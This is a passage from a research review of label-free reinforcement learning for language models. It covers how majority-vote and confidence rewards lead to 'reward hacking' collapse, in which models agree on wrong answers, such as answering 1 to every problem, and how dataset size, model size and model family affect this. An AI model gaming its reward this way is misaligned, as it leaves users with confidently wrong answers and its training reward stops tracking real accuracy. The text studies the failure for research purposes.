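The two models with the highest starting accuracy were still above that starting level after more than three times as many steps as Qwen3-1.7B-Base took to collapse on DAPO. The other three lost accuracy. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern is what one would expect if collapse depends on how often the vote is right at the start of training.

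The number of steps is also a weaker measure of how much training has changed the model when the problem set is fixed. Unanimous rollouts produce no update, so a model whose rollouts agree on every training problem can run for thousands more steps and hardly change. New problems keep producing rollouts that disagree, so the model continues to update.

### More problems

To separate the number of problems from the number of steps, He and colleagues drew random subsets of DAPO and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Every run therefore processed 19,200 problems, counting repeats.

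| Distinct problems | Passes in 600 steps | Result | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable | 3 |
| 128 | 150 | Stable | 3 |
| 512 | About 38 | Reward hacking | 3 |
| 2,048 | About 9 | Reward hacking | 1 |
| 8,192 | About 2.3 | Reward hacking | 1 |
| 16,384 | About 1.2 | Reward hacking | 1 |

The number of updates can't explain these differences. The model never collapsed in three seeds when trained on 32 problems, but always did when trained on 512. For this model and these problems, the threshold lies between 128 and 512 problems, and He and colleagues tested no sizes in between. The model trained on 32 problems also stayed closer to the starting model, reaching a KL divergence of only 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems.

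Some of this stability exists because the model stopped learning. With 32 problems, the majority-vote reward quickly approached 1, so further training would have done little to change or improve the model. True accuracy on those problems stayed high, which means the model had settled on mostly correct answers.

The threshold doesn't carry over to other problems. Wang and colleagues ran TTRL on the 500 problems in MATH-500 for 40 passes at 32 problems per step, or about 600 steps. These are almost exactly the conditions under which He and colleagues saw reward hacking in every seed, yet all five models finished between 4.7 and 17.1 points above their starting accuracy. Training on the easy third of DAPO also caused no collapse, although its roughly 5,800 problems put it well above the threshold.

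Difficulty is one likely reason. MATH-500 is easier than DAPO, and the five models already answered 40 to 74 percent of it correctly. But Wang and colleagues also used instruction-tuned models and half the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) derives a threshold that rises with the model's initial confidence, which would fit both results.

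He and colleagues also compared four full datasets, with one pass over each.

| Dataset | Problems | Approximate steps | Result after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-8k | 8,000 | 125 | Steady or still improving |
| DAPO-17k | 17,000 | 270 | Steady or still improving |
| DeepScaleR-40k | 40,000 | 625 | Reward hacking |
| ORZ-56k | 56,000 | 875 | Reward hacking |

They read this as a sign that larger collections lead to reward hacking, but the runs with more problems also had more steps, and the four collections differ in source and difficulty. DAPO looks safe here only because its run ended after 270 steps. In the fixed-step test, a run on 16,384 DAPO problems showed reward hacking by step 600. The number of steps alone could explain the four results, so only the fixed-step test shows an effect of the number of problems.

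### Whether small sets are safe

The results on small subsets suggest using label-free training on a small set of questions that one wants answered, as TTRL does. He et al. tested this by training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and, for comparison, on all of DAPO with the same batch size. During training on AMC, the true reward and the majority-vote reward both rose and levelled off. Accuracy also improved on AIME 2024, which the model hadn't trained on. During training on DAPO, accuracy rose and then fell, as before.

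Shafayat and colleagues found the same stability when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, though accuracy soon stopped improving. By the end, the model gave the same answer each time it was sampled on nearly every problem. The trained model's majority vote was modestly more accurate than the untrained model's, and the improvement was larger on test sets with more problems.

In a harsher test, He and colleagues sampled 64 responses per problem from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and picked 32 DAPO problems where the most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40 percent of the responses. In the first steps of training, the most common answer was right on one or two of the 32 problems. After 100 steps it was wrong on all of them, and the model's responses increasingly agreed with one another. Even so, accuracy rose on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

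On their conference poster, He and colleagues call this kind of small-scale training "a safe and practical application". The wrong-majority result shows that wrong labels on a few dozen problems needn't damage a model's accuracy elsewhere, but the model may not have learned anything from those labels, since random rewards can also raise the scores of some Qwen models. A run with random rewards on the same 32 problems would help show whether it did.

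Wang and colleagues report that training failed on a small dataset. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 240 passes over the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost all the pseudo-labels were wrong from the start. The share of rollouts giving the most common answer climbed toward 1, and accuracy ended at zero.

The model had little accuracy to lose, since before training it got only 0.8 percent of its responses right, or about 8 of the 960 responses in an evaluation with 32 per problem. The failure also resembles the wrong-majority experiment, because in both the model became increasingly sure of wrong answers to its training problems. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on those same problems and found it was zero, while He and colleagues tested on other contests and found gains. Nobody has reported how the model that failed on AIME 2025 does on other tests, so its general ability may have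 survived.

Their other results are stronger evidence that small sets aren't always safe. The table counts the runs Wang and colleagues marked as collapsed. The small sets are AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, which have 30 to 83 problems. The larger ones are GPQA-Diamond, MATH-500 and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, which have 198 to 1,351.

| Method | Source of the reward | Collapses on small sets | Collapses on larger sets |
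|---|---|---|---|
| RENT | Token-level entropy | 7 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| TTRL | Majority vote | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Co-Reward | Majority votes across rephrased questions | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Weighted vote, with smaller updates when agreement is low | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Collapse was more common on the small sets, all of which have fewer than the 128 problems that He and colleagues found safe. But the small sets include the hardest problems, and the runs on them had fewer steps than the runs on larger sets, so this isn't evidence that having fewer problems does harm. Counting collapses also understates the losses on larger sets, because a fall from 39.5 to 10.9 percent on MMLU-Pro doesn't count as a collapse.

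A small training set therefore doesn't by itself protect a model from collapse. The six collapses of voting methods on small sets all involve AIME 2025 and the two models with the lowest starting accuracy on it, 0.8 and 0.3 percent. Their votes were nearly always wrong, so training had almost no correct answers to reinforce. With the entropy reward, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed on the 83 AMC problems even though it got 34.3 percent of them right before training.

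The number of updates per batch may also matter. Wang and colleagues split each batch into groups of four problems and update the model after each group, so later updates use responses generated by a slightly older version of the model. He and colleagues found that this kind of splitting makes collapse happen sooner.

When training on a small set stays stable, it often ends with the model giving the same answer to a problem every time. In four of the five TTRL runs on AIME 2024, the final accuracy, averaged over 32 responses per problem, equals a whole number of problems out of 30 (one, four, five or six). The simplest explanation is that the model had come to get each problem either always right or always wrong.

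### Larger models

He et al. compared two pairs of models, and in both the smaller model stayed stable for longer, even though larger models' votes are more often right. On DAPO, Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base. OctoThinker-3B, a Llama model with extra mathematical training, stayed stable for about 40 steps longer than the 8B version. They suggest that larger models are more sensitive to errors in the pseudo-rewards and settle on bad solutions sooner, but they didn't test this explanation.

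By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that larger models collapsed less often. Across all methods and benchmarks, 5 of 24 runs collapsed for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 4 for the 3B model and 2 for the 7B model. But they measured whether a model had collapsed by the end of a fixed amount of training, while the other study measured how soon a model collapsed, using thousands of problems rather than far fewer. Larger models could reach agreement sooner in both settings but do better only where the agreed answer is usually correct. Nobody has tested this by training several sizes of one model on both large and small problem sets.

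Shafayat and colleagues report one of the few results above 8 billion parameters. They repeated their experiments with Qwen3-14B-Base, which is twice the size of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from a newer generation, and the overall pattern was much the same. The larger model collapsed on DAPO, stayed stable on MATH-12k and gave mixed results on the older AIME problems. On the easiest third of DAPO, it trained for three passes without collapsing, even though the smaller model's responses had determined which problems counted as easy.

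### Model family and earlier training

He and colleagues trained 11 models on DAPO with majority voting to see how the starting model affects collapse. Some had only been pretrained, some had extra mathematical training, and others had supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Two of their comparisons show that the starting model can matter a lot.

| Model | Earlier training | Result on DAPO |
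|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pretraining only | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fine-tuning on reasoning | Reward accuracy above 80 percent throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretraining only | Collapses by step 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Supervised fine-tuning | Improves at first, then collapses |

Fine-tuning helped in both pairs, but what the model learned from it also mattered. The Qwen models with mathematical training or strong supervised fine-tuning stayed stable, while the ordinary instruction-tuned model became unanimous by about step 180, as the pretrained one did. All the Llama models eventually collapsed, though the instruction-tuned one lasted longest. The stable Qwen runs were short, however, since one pass over DAPO is only about 270 steps.

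He et al. conclude that the Qwen family is fundamentally more stable than Llama. But their Qwen models have 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, while four of their five Llama models have 8 billion. They also report that larger models collapse sooner, so size could account for some of the difference. Wang et al. offer a fairer comparison between two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each. The Llama model collapsed in 8 of 24 runs and the Qwen model in 4. This supports a difference between the families, though the Llama model also started with lower accuracy on five of the six benchmarks.

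A model's generation also seems to matter. He and colleagues found that Qwen3 models became unanimous more gradually than Qwen2.5 models. They attribute this to better calibration, meaning that the newer models' confidence is a better guide to whether they are right. This explanation is plausible, but the two generations differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish it.

### The Model Collapse Step

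Because starting models differ so much, He and colleagues propose using collapse to test them. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent during majority-vote training. A later collapse is supposed to indicate a better starting model for ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers.

Reward accuracy can fall that low only when the rollouts for nearly every problem agree on a wrong answer, so the Model Collapse Step marks the end of a collapse. Test accuracy will have peaked well before then, so the measure can't be used to decide when to stop training.

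He et al. tested the measure on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They compared the step at which each model collapsed with the model's gain on AIME 2024 after one pass of training on DAPO with true answers. Models that collapsed at later steps gained more. The collapse step predicted these gains at least as well as a common alternative, the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 before training.

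To reduce the compute needed for the test, He and colleagues used settings that speed up collapse, with an update after every problem. The seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps, or 662 in total. The researchers estimate that this took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on true answers, which is 5.6 times as many. Both totals are rough because they assume that every response is 7,000 tokens long, close to the maximum.

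Seven models are a small sample. Three collapse within 22 steps and the other four last at least 112, so the measure may do little more than separate weak starting models from strong ones. Oddly, it would also rank Qwen3-1.7B-Base above the larger Qwen3-4B-Base as a starting point for training on true answers, because the smaller model lasts longer.

The test, as He and colleagues define it, needs true answers to compute reward accuracy, though they say it needs none. A label-free version might record when the majority-vote reward reaches 1. That version would need to be tested separately, because a model's answers can also become unanimous by being right, as those of Qwen3-1.7B-Base largely did on 32 problems.

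### Above 14 billion parameters and outside mathematics

There is little evidence on how larger models behave over long runs. Zuo and colleagues trained models with up to 32 billion parameters, but on individual benchmarks with at most 500 problems. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports gains from the majority vote for a 7B model trained on GSM8K, using a simpler method that fine-tunes the model on the responses matching the vote. It leaves reinforcement learning and larger models to future work. Because results for smaller models conflict, there is no sound basis for predicting whether or when a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would collapse.

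Outside mathematics, the clearest test of long training is on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. After 40 passes of TTRL, the accuracy of the five models that Wang and colleagues tested had changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points, and none had collapsed. But four of the five started between 24 and 30 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so they had little accuracy above chance to lose. With the entropy reward, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 29.6 to 7.8 percent, far below guessing, and one other model also collapsed.

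Long training runs have been tested less on programming and free-form questions than on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues trained on programming problems for only 50 steps, far fewer than SRT's long mathematics run took to reach peak accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained on 18,000 free-form questions, about as many as DAPO contains, and found gains on MMLU-Pro. This result is encouraging for training on a large dataset outside mathematics, but it doesn't show what would happen after several more passes through the data.

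Majority voting doesn't work for open-ended writing because there are no answers to count. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) considers rewards from a model's own agreement or confidence inapplicable or poorly suited to such tasks, and uses a second model to score the responses instead. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training with less human supervision, argues that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. If so, intrinsic rewards would be most at risk in long tasks with many actions, where errors can build up before any answer appears. The long runs described above all use questions that a model answers in a single response.

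## Why training concentrates on answers the model already prefers

A reward for agreement favors whichever answer is already most common, so each update should make that answer even more common. He et al. formalize this intuition in a theorem, arguing that training with any intrinsic reward leads to sharpening, the concentration of probability on responses the model already preferred. They use sharpening to explain both the early gains and the later collapse, though their mathematics explains the gains much better.

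### A single update

The derivation starts from the usual objective, the expected reward minus a KL penalty of size $\beta$. For a fixed reward $r(x,y)$, the policy that maximizes this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Majority voting gives a reward of 1 or 0, so responses with the majority answer gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ and all others a factor of 1, before $Z(x)$ rescales them.

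Let $p$ be the share of responses that give the majority answer. If the reference is the current policy, the share after a complete update, $p'$, satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the majority answer starts with a share of 0.40 and $\beta=1$. Its odds are $0.40/0.60\approx0.67$. The first update multiplies these odds by $e\approx2.72$ to give 1.81, which is a share of 0.64. A second update raises the share to 0.83 and a third to 0.93.

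The probabilities of the other answers shrink in proportion. One that starts at 0.20 falls to 0.12, then 0.06, then 0.02. The formula doesn't include correctness, so if that answer is the right one, three updates cut the model's accuracy on the problem from 20 percent to about 2 percent.

Updates of this form have a longer history outside language modeling, where they are called multiplicative weights. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards, notes that as the steps become small, these updates turn into the replicator equation, which describes how fitter types spread through a population. When the reward is a majority vote, the majority answer's share of responses, $p$, grows at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$. Growth is slow when the share is small, fastest when it is one half, and slow again as it approaches one.

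In practice, training takes only a small gradient step toward the best policy, so He and colleagues assume that the new share lies somewhere between the old share and the optimum.

### The convergence theorem

Theorem 1 of He and colleagues describes what happens when a model repeats this update many times. It has two assumptions. The vote must pick the same answer at every step as it did at the start, and the share of that answer must rise at every step. The share then converges to 1, with the remainder shrinking geometrically at rate $e^{-1/\beta}$, and the policy converges to

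$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\pi^{(k)}(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y':\,a(y')=a_0}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)} & \text{if } a(y)=a_0\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $a_0$ is the first majority answer and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the untrained model. In this limit the model always gives the answer $a_0$. Among the responses that reach it, the relative probabilities are the same as before training, so the model may still reason and phrase things in many ways.

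These assumptions are not enough for the proof. A share can rise at every step and still never pass 0.60, as in the sequence 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on. In their appendix, He and colleagues use a stronger condition, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. The proof also has an inequality reversed. It assumes that the remainder always shrinks as quickly as it does near the end, but it shrinks most slowly at the start. Using the starting rate as the bound fixes the error. In the example, the remainder falls by 41 percent in the first update and by more in each later one.

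The geometric rate is less certain than the limit because it equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ only if every update reaches the optimum. Ding analyzes a simpler case with two possible answers, three votes per problem and no KL penalty. The average push on the log-odds of an answer with share $p$ is then proportional to $p(1-p)(2p-1)$. This favors whichever answer is ahead, but the push fades as that answer's share nears 1. With a constant learning rate, the trailing answer's share therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps, which is much slower than geometric. The leading answer's share still approaches 1, even though the updates don't each reach the optimum.

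### What the reference model changes

The derivation resets the reference to the current policy at every step, so the penalty never pulls the model back toward where it began. The standard objective keeps the starting model as the reference throughout. He et al. don't work out that case, but their formula implies that with a starting share of 0.40 and $\beta=1$, the optimum is 0.64 at every step. Sharpening stops once the share reaches 0.64, because the penalty then balances the reward.

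*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a mathematical study of GRPO, gives a related result for rewards that track success. When the objective includes a reference model, any fixed point of training has a higher success rate than the reference model, but $\beta$ must be large enough to guarantee that training converges to a fixed point.

The distinction hardly matters in practice, because the penalties are so small. When He and colleagues tested a penalty on majority voting, they set $\beta$ to 0.005, which makes the odds multiplier $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$. Even with a fixed reference, an answer that started with one response in a million could take virtually all the probability. Stopping the share at 0.95 in the example would take a $\beta$ of about 0.3, 60 times as large. The small $\beta$ may be why the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

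Their default runs have no penalty. With $\beta=0$, the optimum immediately puts all probability on the majority answer, so the learning rate and the number of updates determine how fast the model sharpens. These experiments should therefore produce near-total concentration, but the weak or missing penalty explains it better than the resetting reference does.

### Whether the first majority wins

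The theorem also assumes that the majority answer never changes during training. To test this assumption, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on single problems from MATH-500 for 50 steps, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The table shows the percentage of rollouts that gave the majority answer.

| Problem | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 12.7 | 39 | 91 | 99.8 |
| 187 | 6.6 | 18 | 80 | 99.0 |
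| 262 | 15.1 | 40 | 90 | 99.4 |
| 122 | 11.3 | 34 | 84 | 98.5 |

The majority answer never changed on any of the four problems, and its share rose at each of the first ten steps. The share grew slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, as the replicator equation predicts. On problem 146, the combined share of all other answers fell from 8.9 to 0.2 percent over the last 30 steps, shrinking by an average of about 12 percent per step, so geometric decay describes this run reasonably well.

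The experiment used 1,024 rollouts, but the default is 8. The leading answer to problem 187 began with 6.6 percent of the responses, so a group of eight would miss it 58 percent of the time. The experiment shows that the initially most common answer wins when the vote measures its share accurately, but not that it wins with the votes used in ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues bound the risk of a misleading vote. If there are two possible answers and the more likely one has probability $\rho$, the chance that the majority of $m$ samples disagrees with it is at most

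$$\exp\left(-2m\left(\rho-\tfrac12\right)^2\right)$$

For $\rho=0.6$ and 1,024 samples, the bound is about one in a billion. For eight samples it is 0.85, which guarantees very little. The exact probability for eight samples is lower but still worrying, since the less likely answer wins outright 17 percent of the time and another 23 percent of votes are tied.

These mistakes can decide the final answer. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies questions where two answers start out almost equally likely. A few chance votes can put the initially less likely answer ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. In one simulated example with ten options and groups of eight, that answer won 30 percent of the runs. A smaller learning rate lets more votes influence the outcome, which improves the initial leader's chances.

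The initially most likely answer can also lose in a second way. A network's answers share parameters, so an update that makes an unlikely answer less likely also changes the probabilities of the top two answers, possibly by different amounts. If the top answer is more closely tied to the unlikely answers than the second is, its probability falls with theirs. Hwang and colleagues measured these ties before training three models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Their predictions of which answer would win were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes.

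Once an answer had won, it stayed ahead. In the sets that Hwang and colleagues trained for 300 steps, 1,792 questions reached a point where one answer had 95 percent of the probability, and no other answer ever overtook it. Their answers are single letters with no written reasoning, so the races may run differently in long mathematical responses. Still, the theorem needs a small correction: training concentrates on the answer that wins the early votes, which is usually but not always the one that was most likely at the start. (Adding a reward for exploration can change the outcome too: in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), one such setting held the top answer's average share to between 0.56 and 0.67.)

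### Other intrinsic rewards

Theorem 1 covers only majority voting. To extend the argument, He and colleagues write most intrinsic rewards in one form,

$$r(x,y)=\psi\left(\frac{\sigma}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}H(q_i,\pi_i)\right),\qquad H(q,\pi)=-\sum_v q(v)\log\pi(v)$$

The distribution $\pi_i$ is the model's, and $q_i$ is the anchor distribution it is compared with. The cross-entropy $H(q,\pi)$ is large when $\pi$ gives little probability to outcomes that are likely under $q$. The set $I$ contains either every token position or only the final answer. The sign $\sigma$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\psi$ is an increasing function.

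| Reward | Level | Anchor | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Final answer | All weight on the response's answer | − |
| Semantic cluster | Final answer | All weight on the response's answer | − |
| Sequence probability | Tokens | All weight on the token drawn | − |
| Average log-probability | Tokens | All weight on the token drawn | − |
| Token-level entropy | Tokens | The model's own distribution | − |
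| Self-certainty | Tokens | Uniform distribution | + |

When half the responses give the same answer, the semantic-cluster reward for that answer is 0.5, the cluster's share of the responses. The anchor puts all its weight on that answer, so the cross-entropy is $-\log 0.5$, and taking the exponential of its negative gives 0.5. Majority voting is the limiting case in which the largest cluster gets a reward of 1 and all others get 0.

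He and colleagues argue that, for the rewards with a negative sign, responses to which the model assigns a higher probability also earn a higher reward. Each update then widens the probability gap between a favored response and the other responses, which keeps or increases the difference in reward. This cycle repeats until one response or answer dominates.

Self-certainty needs separate treatment because it rewards distance from a uniform distribution at each position, regardless of which token the model drew. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.99. A response that takes that token and a response that takes a very unlikely one get the same score at that position, so a less probable response can earn as much as a more probable one. He et al. still expect self-certainty to sharpen the model, since peaked distributions score higher, but they don't prove it.

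The same objection applies to token-level entropy, which also ignores the token drawn, even though it has a negative sign. Average log-probability has a different problem because it ignores length. A response of 10 tokens with probability 0.9 each has a total probability of 0.35, and one of 100 tokens with probability 0.98 each has a total of 0.13. The longer response is less probable but earns the higher reward. He and colleagues call their argument a proof sketch and rely on experiments for the rest. The argument works well for sequence probability and for rewards based on final answers. For the other token-level rewards, sharpening reasonably describes what training does, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

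### An earlier theory of sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that a model could improve without new information because it may assign high probability to a good response yet rarely find it. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is computationally intractable in the worst case. Training can store the result of that search in the model.

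Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, can miss the most probable response. Suppose a response can begin with A, which has probability 0.6, or with B, which has probability 0.4. If A has two equally likely continuations and B has only one, greedy decoding starts with A and produces a response with probability 0.3, even though the response that starts with B has probability 0.4. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable response once that response has a probability above one half, so sharpening only has to raise its probability past that point.

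They call a model $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if it gives the most probable responses of the base model at least $1-\delta$ of the probability on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. The difficulty of getting there depends on a coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the most probable response. If that response has a probability of one in a thousand, it takes about a thousand samples to see it. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns by sampling responses and reading off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on the most probable of many samples comes close to this limit.

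In their theory, reinforcement learning also requires the best response to be more probable than every other by some margin, because responses with nearly equal probabilities earn nearly equal rewards. With a fixed base model and the log-probability as reward, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}^{1+1/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$, a response that was 1.1 times as likely as another becomes only 1.21 times as likely. A small margin therefore requires a very small $\beta$ and many more samples. However, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid the dependence on coverage when the model class has enough structure.

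Voting on final answers makes coverage much less of an obstacle, because many different responses can give the same answer. An answer with a share of 0.40 appears once every 2.5 samples on average, even if each individual response is extremely rare. Voting still has problems when the two leading answers have similar shares.

Concentrating on a model's most probable responses helps only if those responses are also good. Huang and colleagues tested this on seven models and six tasks by sampling 50 responses to each question and keeping the most probable one. That response always beat a random sample, but it beat greedy decoding only for some combinations of model and task. The method failed when the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide to quality, and when the model favored short responses that skipped the reasoning. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses gave relative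 gains over greedy decoding of 2 to 19 percent in four tests, measured at the best checkpoint of each run.

In this theory, unlike the one for majority voting, the reward always comes from the untrained model. Sharpening therefore has a fixed target, and once the model reaches it, the reward doesn't favor any further change.

### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues also looked for sharpening on individual problems. They drew 25 at random from MATH-500 and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 100 steps, using average log-probability as the reward. On 22 problems, training did not change whether the greedy answer was right and only made the model more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

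Even the three exceptions fit the theory to some extent. In the two problems that training corrected, the greedy answer was wrong but the highest-reward response was usually right, so the model moved toward that response. In the problem that went wrong, the highest-reward response kept switching between right and wrong answers. This experiment didn't use voting, so it supports the general idea of sharpening but not Theorem 1 in particular.

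In a second experiment, He and colleagues chose six problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong and again trained on each one alone. The model grew more confident in its errors on those problems, but its greedy answers to two problems it hadn't trained on changed from wrong to right.

The result is striking but small. The two test problems, numbers 76 and 131, are the same two that training had corrected in the first experiment, so they were already known to change easily. Still, the experiment shows that training on one problem can change the answer to another, which a theory that treats each problem separately leaves out.

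Prompts influence one another far more in ordinary training. Wilson and colleagues estimate that, with 64 to 128 prompts per batch, a prompt's own gradient accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that prompt, and nearly all the change comes from the rest of the batch. An experiment with one problem per batch therefore isolates the effect of a prompt's own gradient, which is normally tiny compared with the effect of the other prompts.

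### Why separate sharpening predicts a plateau

Suppose a model trains on 100 problems. On 60 of them, the right answer is the most common and makes up half the responses. On the other 40, a wrong answer is the most common, and the right one makes up 20 percent. Pass@1 starts at 38 percent. If training sharpens the model's answers to each problem separately and the most common answer never changes, the model ends up always right on the 60 and always wrong on the 40. Pass@1 rises to 60 percent, the majority-vote accuracy before training, and stays there.

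This explains the early gains well, since a single response becomes as accurate as the vote. But on the other 40 problems, the model stops giving the right answers it used to give occasionally.

Sharpening can also lower pass@1, but only to the plateau. Accuracy may briefly rise above the plateau if the model first settles on answers to the problems where the majority is right, then drop back as it settles on wrong answers to the others. If nearly all the majorities are wrong initially, the plateau is close to zero. This is enough to explain why accuracy fell to zero in Wang and colleagues' run on AIME 2025, and why He and colleagues' model became unanimously wrong on the 32 problems with wrong majorities.

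This effect doesn't fully explain why the SRT model on DAPO ended up answering every problem with 1, because the model had to stop giving correct answers that had been winning the vote. The timing doesn't fit either, since the SRT model's accuracy peaked before it had seen any problem twice, while the four problems in the table above took around 20 steps each to reach 80 or 90 percent agreement.

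He et al. produced another collapse of this kind while testing their formula. They generated eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts, computed the votes once, and made 1,024 updates with those fixed rewards. The majority-vote reward reached 1, as the formula predicts. Accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC dropped to zero, which the formula doesn't predict because it covers only the training prompts. Drifting votes can't have caused the drop, since the pseudo-labels never changed, but reusing old responses for so many updates may have.

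Training can also raise accuracy above the plateau. Wilson and colleagues point out that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote on MATH-500 from 66.4 to 85.2 percent, whereas sharpening the answers to each problem separately would have left it unchanged. In their own experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base began with wrong majority answers on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, its majority answers were correct on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

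Ding makes the same argument from theory. In simulations with few enough problems, the model settles on its majority answer to each problem, and accuracy stays near its initial level while the reward rises. Sharpening on separate problems therefore doesn't by itself explain a fall below the initial majority accuracy. Ding proposes that the cause is the parameters the problems share.

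## Why collapse depends on the number of training problems

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for the same number of updates on different numbers of DAPO problems. It stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems and collapsed on 512 or more. Sharpening each problem separately can't explain this, because its effect on a problem wouldn't depend on the size of the set. Small sets may instead change the model only locally, training on them may nearly stop, or a bias shared by all the problems may have more time to grow on large sets.

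### Local overfitting

He et al. suggest that the model merely overfits when the training set is small. They argue that even a perfect fit to 32 problems would teach it only isolated facts, whereas fitting a large set requires changes to many parameters and so shifts its general behavior. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice that on 512. They also cite earlier work in which models forgot more the further they moved from their starting point.

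This measurement doesn't test the hypothesis well. Their formula averages the divergence over the training problems, but the hypothesis is about all the other problems. A model that had overfitted 32 problems should have moved a long way on those and hardly at all elsewhere. A small divergence on the training problems shows that the model changed little there, which isn't what overfitting predicts. The larger figure for 512 problems may also be a result of collapse and not its cause, since a collapsed model gives answers that the starting model rarely gave. (The 0.057 is probably an average per token. If it covered whole responses, the starting model would already have given its eventual answers about 94 percent of the time.)

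The accuracy results are also evidence against a purely local change. After training on 32 problems whose majority answers were wrong, the model became more accurate on two contests it hadn't trained on. He et al. take this as a sign that its general reasoning survived. But learning 32 isolated and mostly wrong facts shouldn't have improved its accuracy on other problems, so the updates must have had some wider effect.

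### Loss of the training signal

A simpler possibility is that training on a small set nearly stops. This is an inference from He and colleagues' settings, and nobody has tested it directly. In those settings, a problem contributes nothing to the update when all eight of its rollouts give the same answer. If the majority answer has a probability of 90 percent, all eight rollouts agree on it 43 percent of the time. At 99 percent, they do so 92 percent of the time.

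Over 600 steps, a model goes through the smallest set of problems 600 times and the largest barely once, so only the model trained on the smallest set has many chances to become unanimous in its answers. It quickly did, and it may have avoided collapse for 600 steps because only the early steps changed it much, which would also explain its small KL divergence.

This explains why a run on a small set stops changing, but not why a run on a large set collapses. Models trained on true answers to thousands of problems also keep updating, but their accuracy doesn't collapse. Something about using a majority vote as the reward must therefore make continued updates harmful.

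Small training sets also don't protect against every kind of reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the reward comes from an AI judge, and cutting the training set to a fifth of its size sped up the hacking. A trick that persuades the judge can work on many problems, so the model can learn it from a few examples. With a majority vote, by contrast, the model can earn the full reward by settling on a different answer to each problem. This raises the question of why a model trained on many problems would stop doing that and give them all the same answer.

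### A bias that all the problems share

Ding proposes a theory in which the number of problems matters directly. Each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, + and −, and $z_i$ is the log-odds that the model answers + on problem $i$. At $z_i=0$ the answers are equally likely. At 0.5 the model answers + 62 percent of the time, and at −0.5 it answers − 62 percent of the time. The log-odds have two parts:

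$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

Each problem $i$ has its own parameter $u_i$, and all problems share the parameter $v$. Raising $v$ moves every problem toward +, and the coupling $\lambda$ sets how strongly $v$ affects each one. In a language model, $v$ would represent anything that moves all answers the same way, such as a bias toward short answers or a particular number.

With three votes per problem, the average push on the log-odds is the one given earlier for a single problem,

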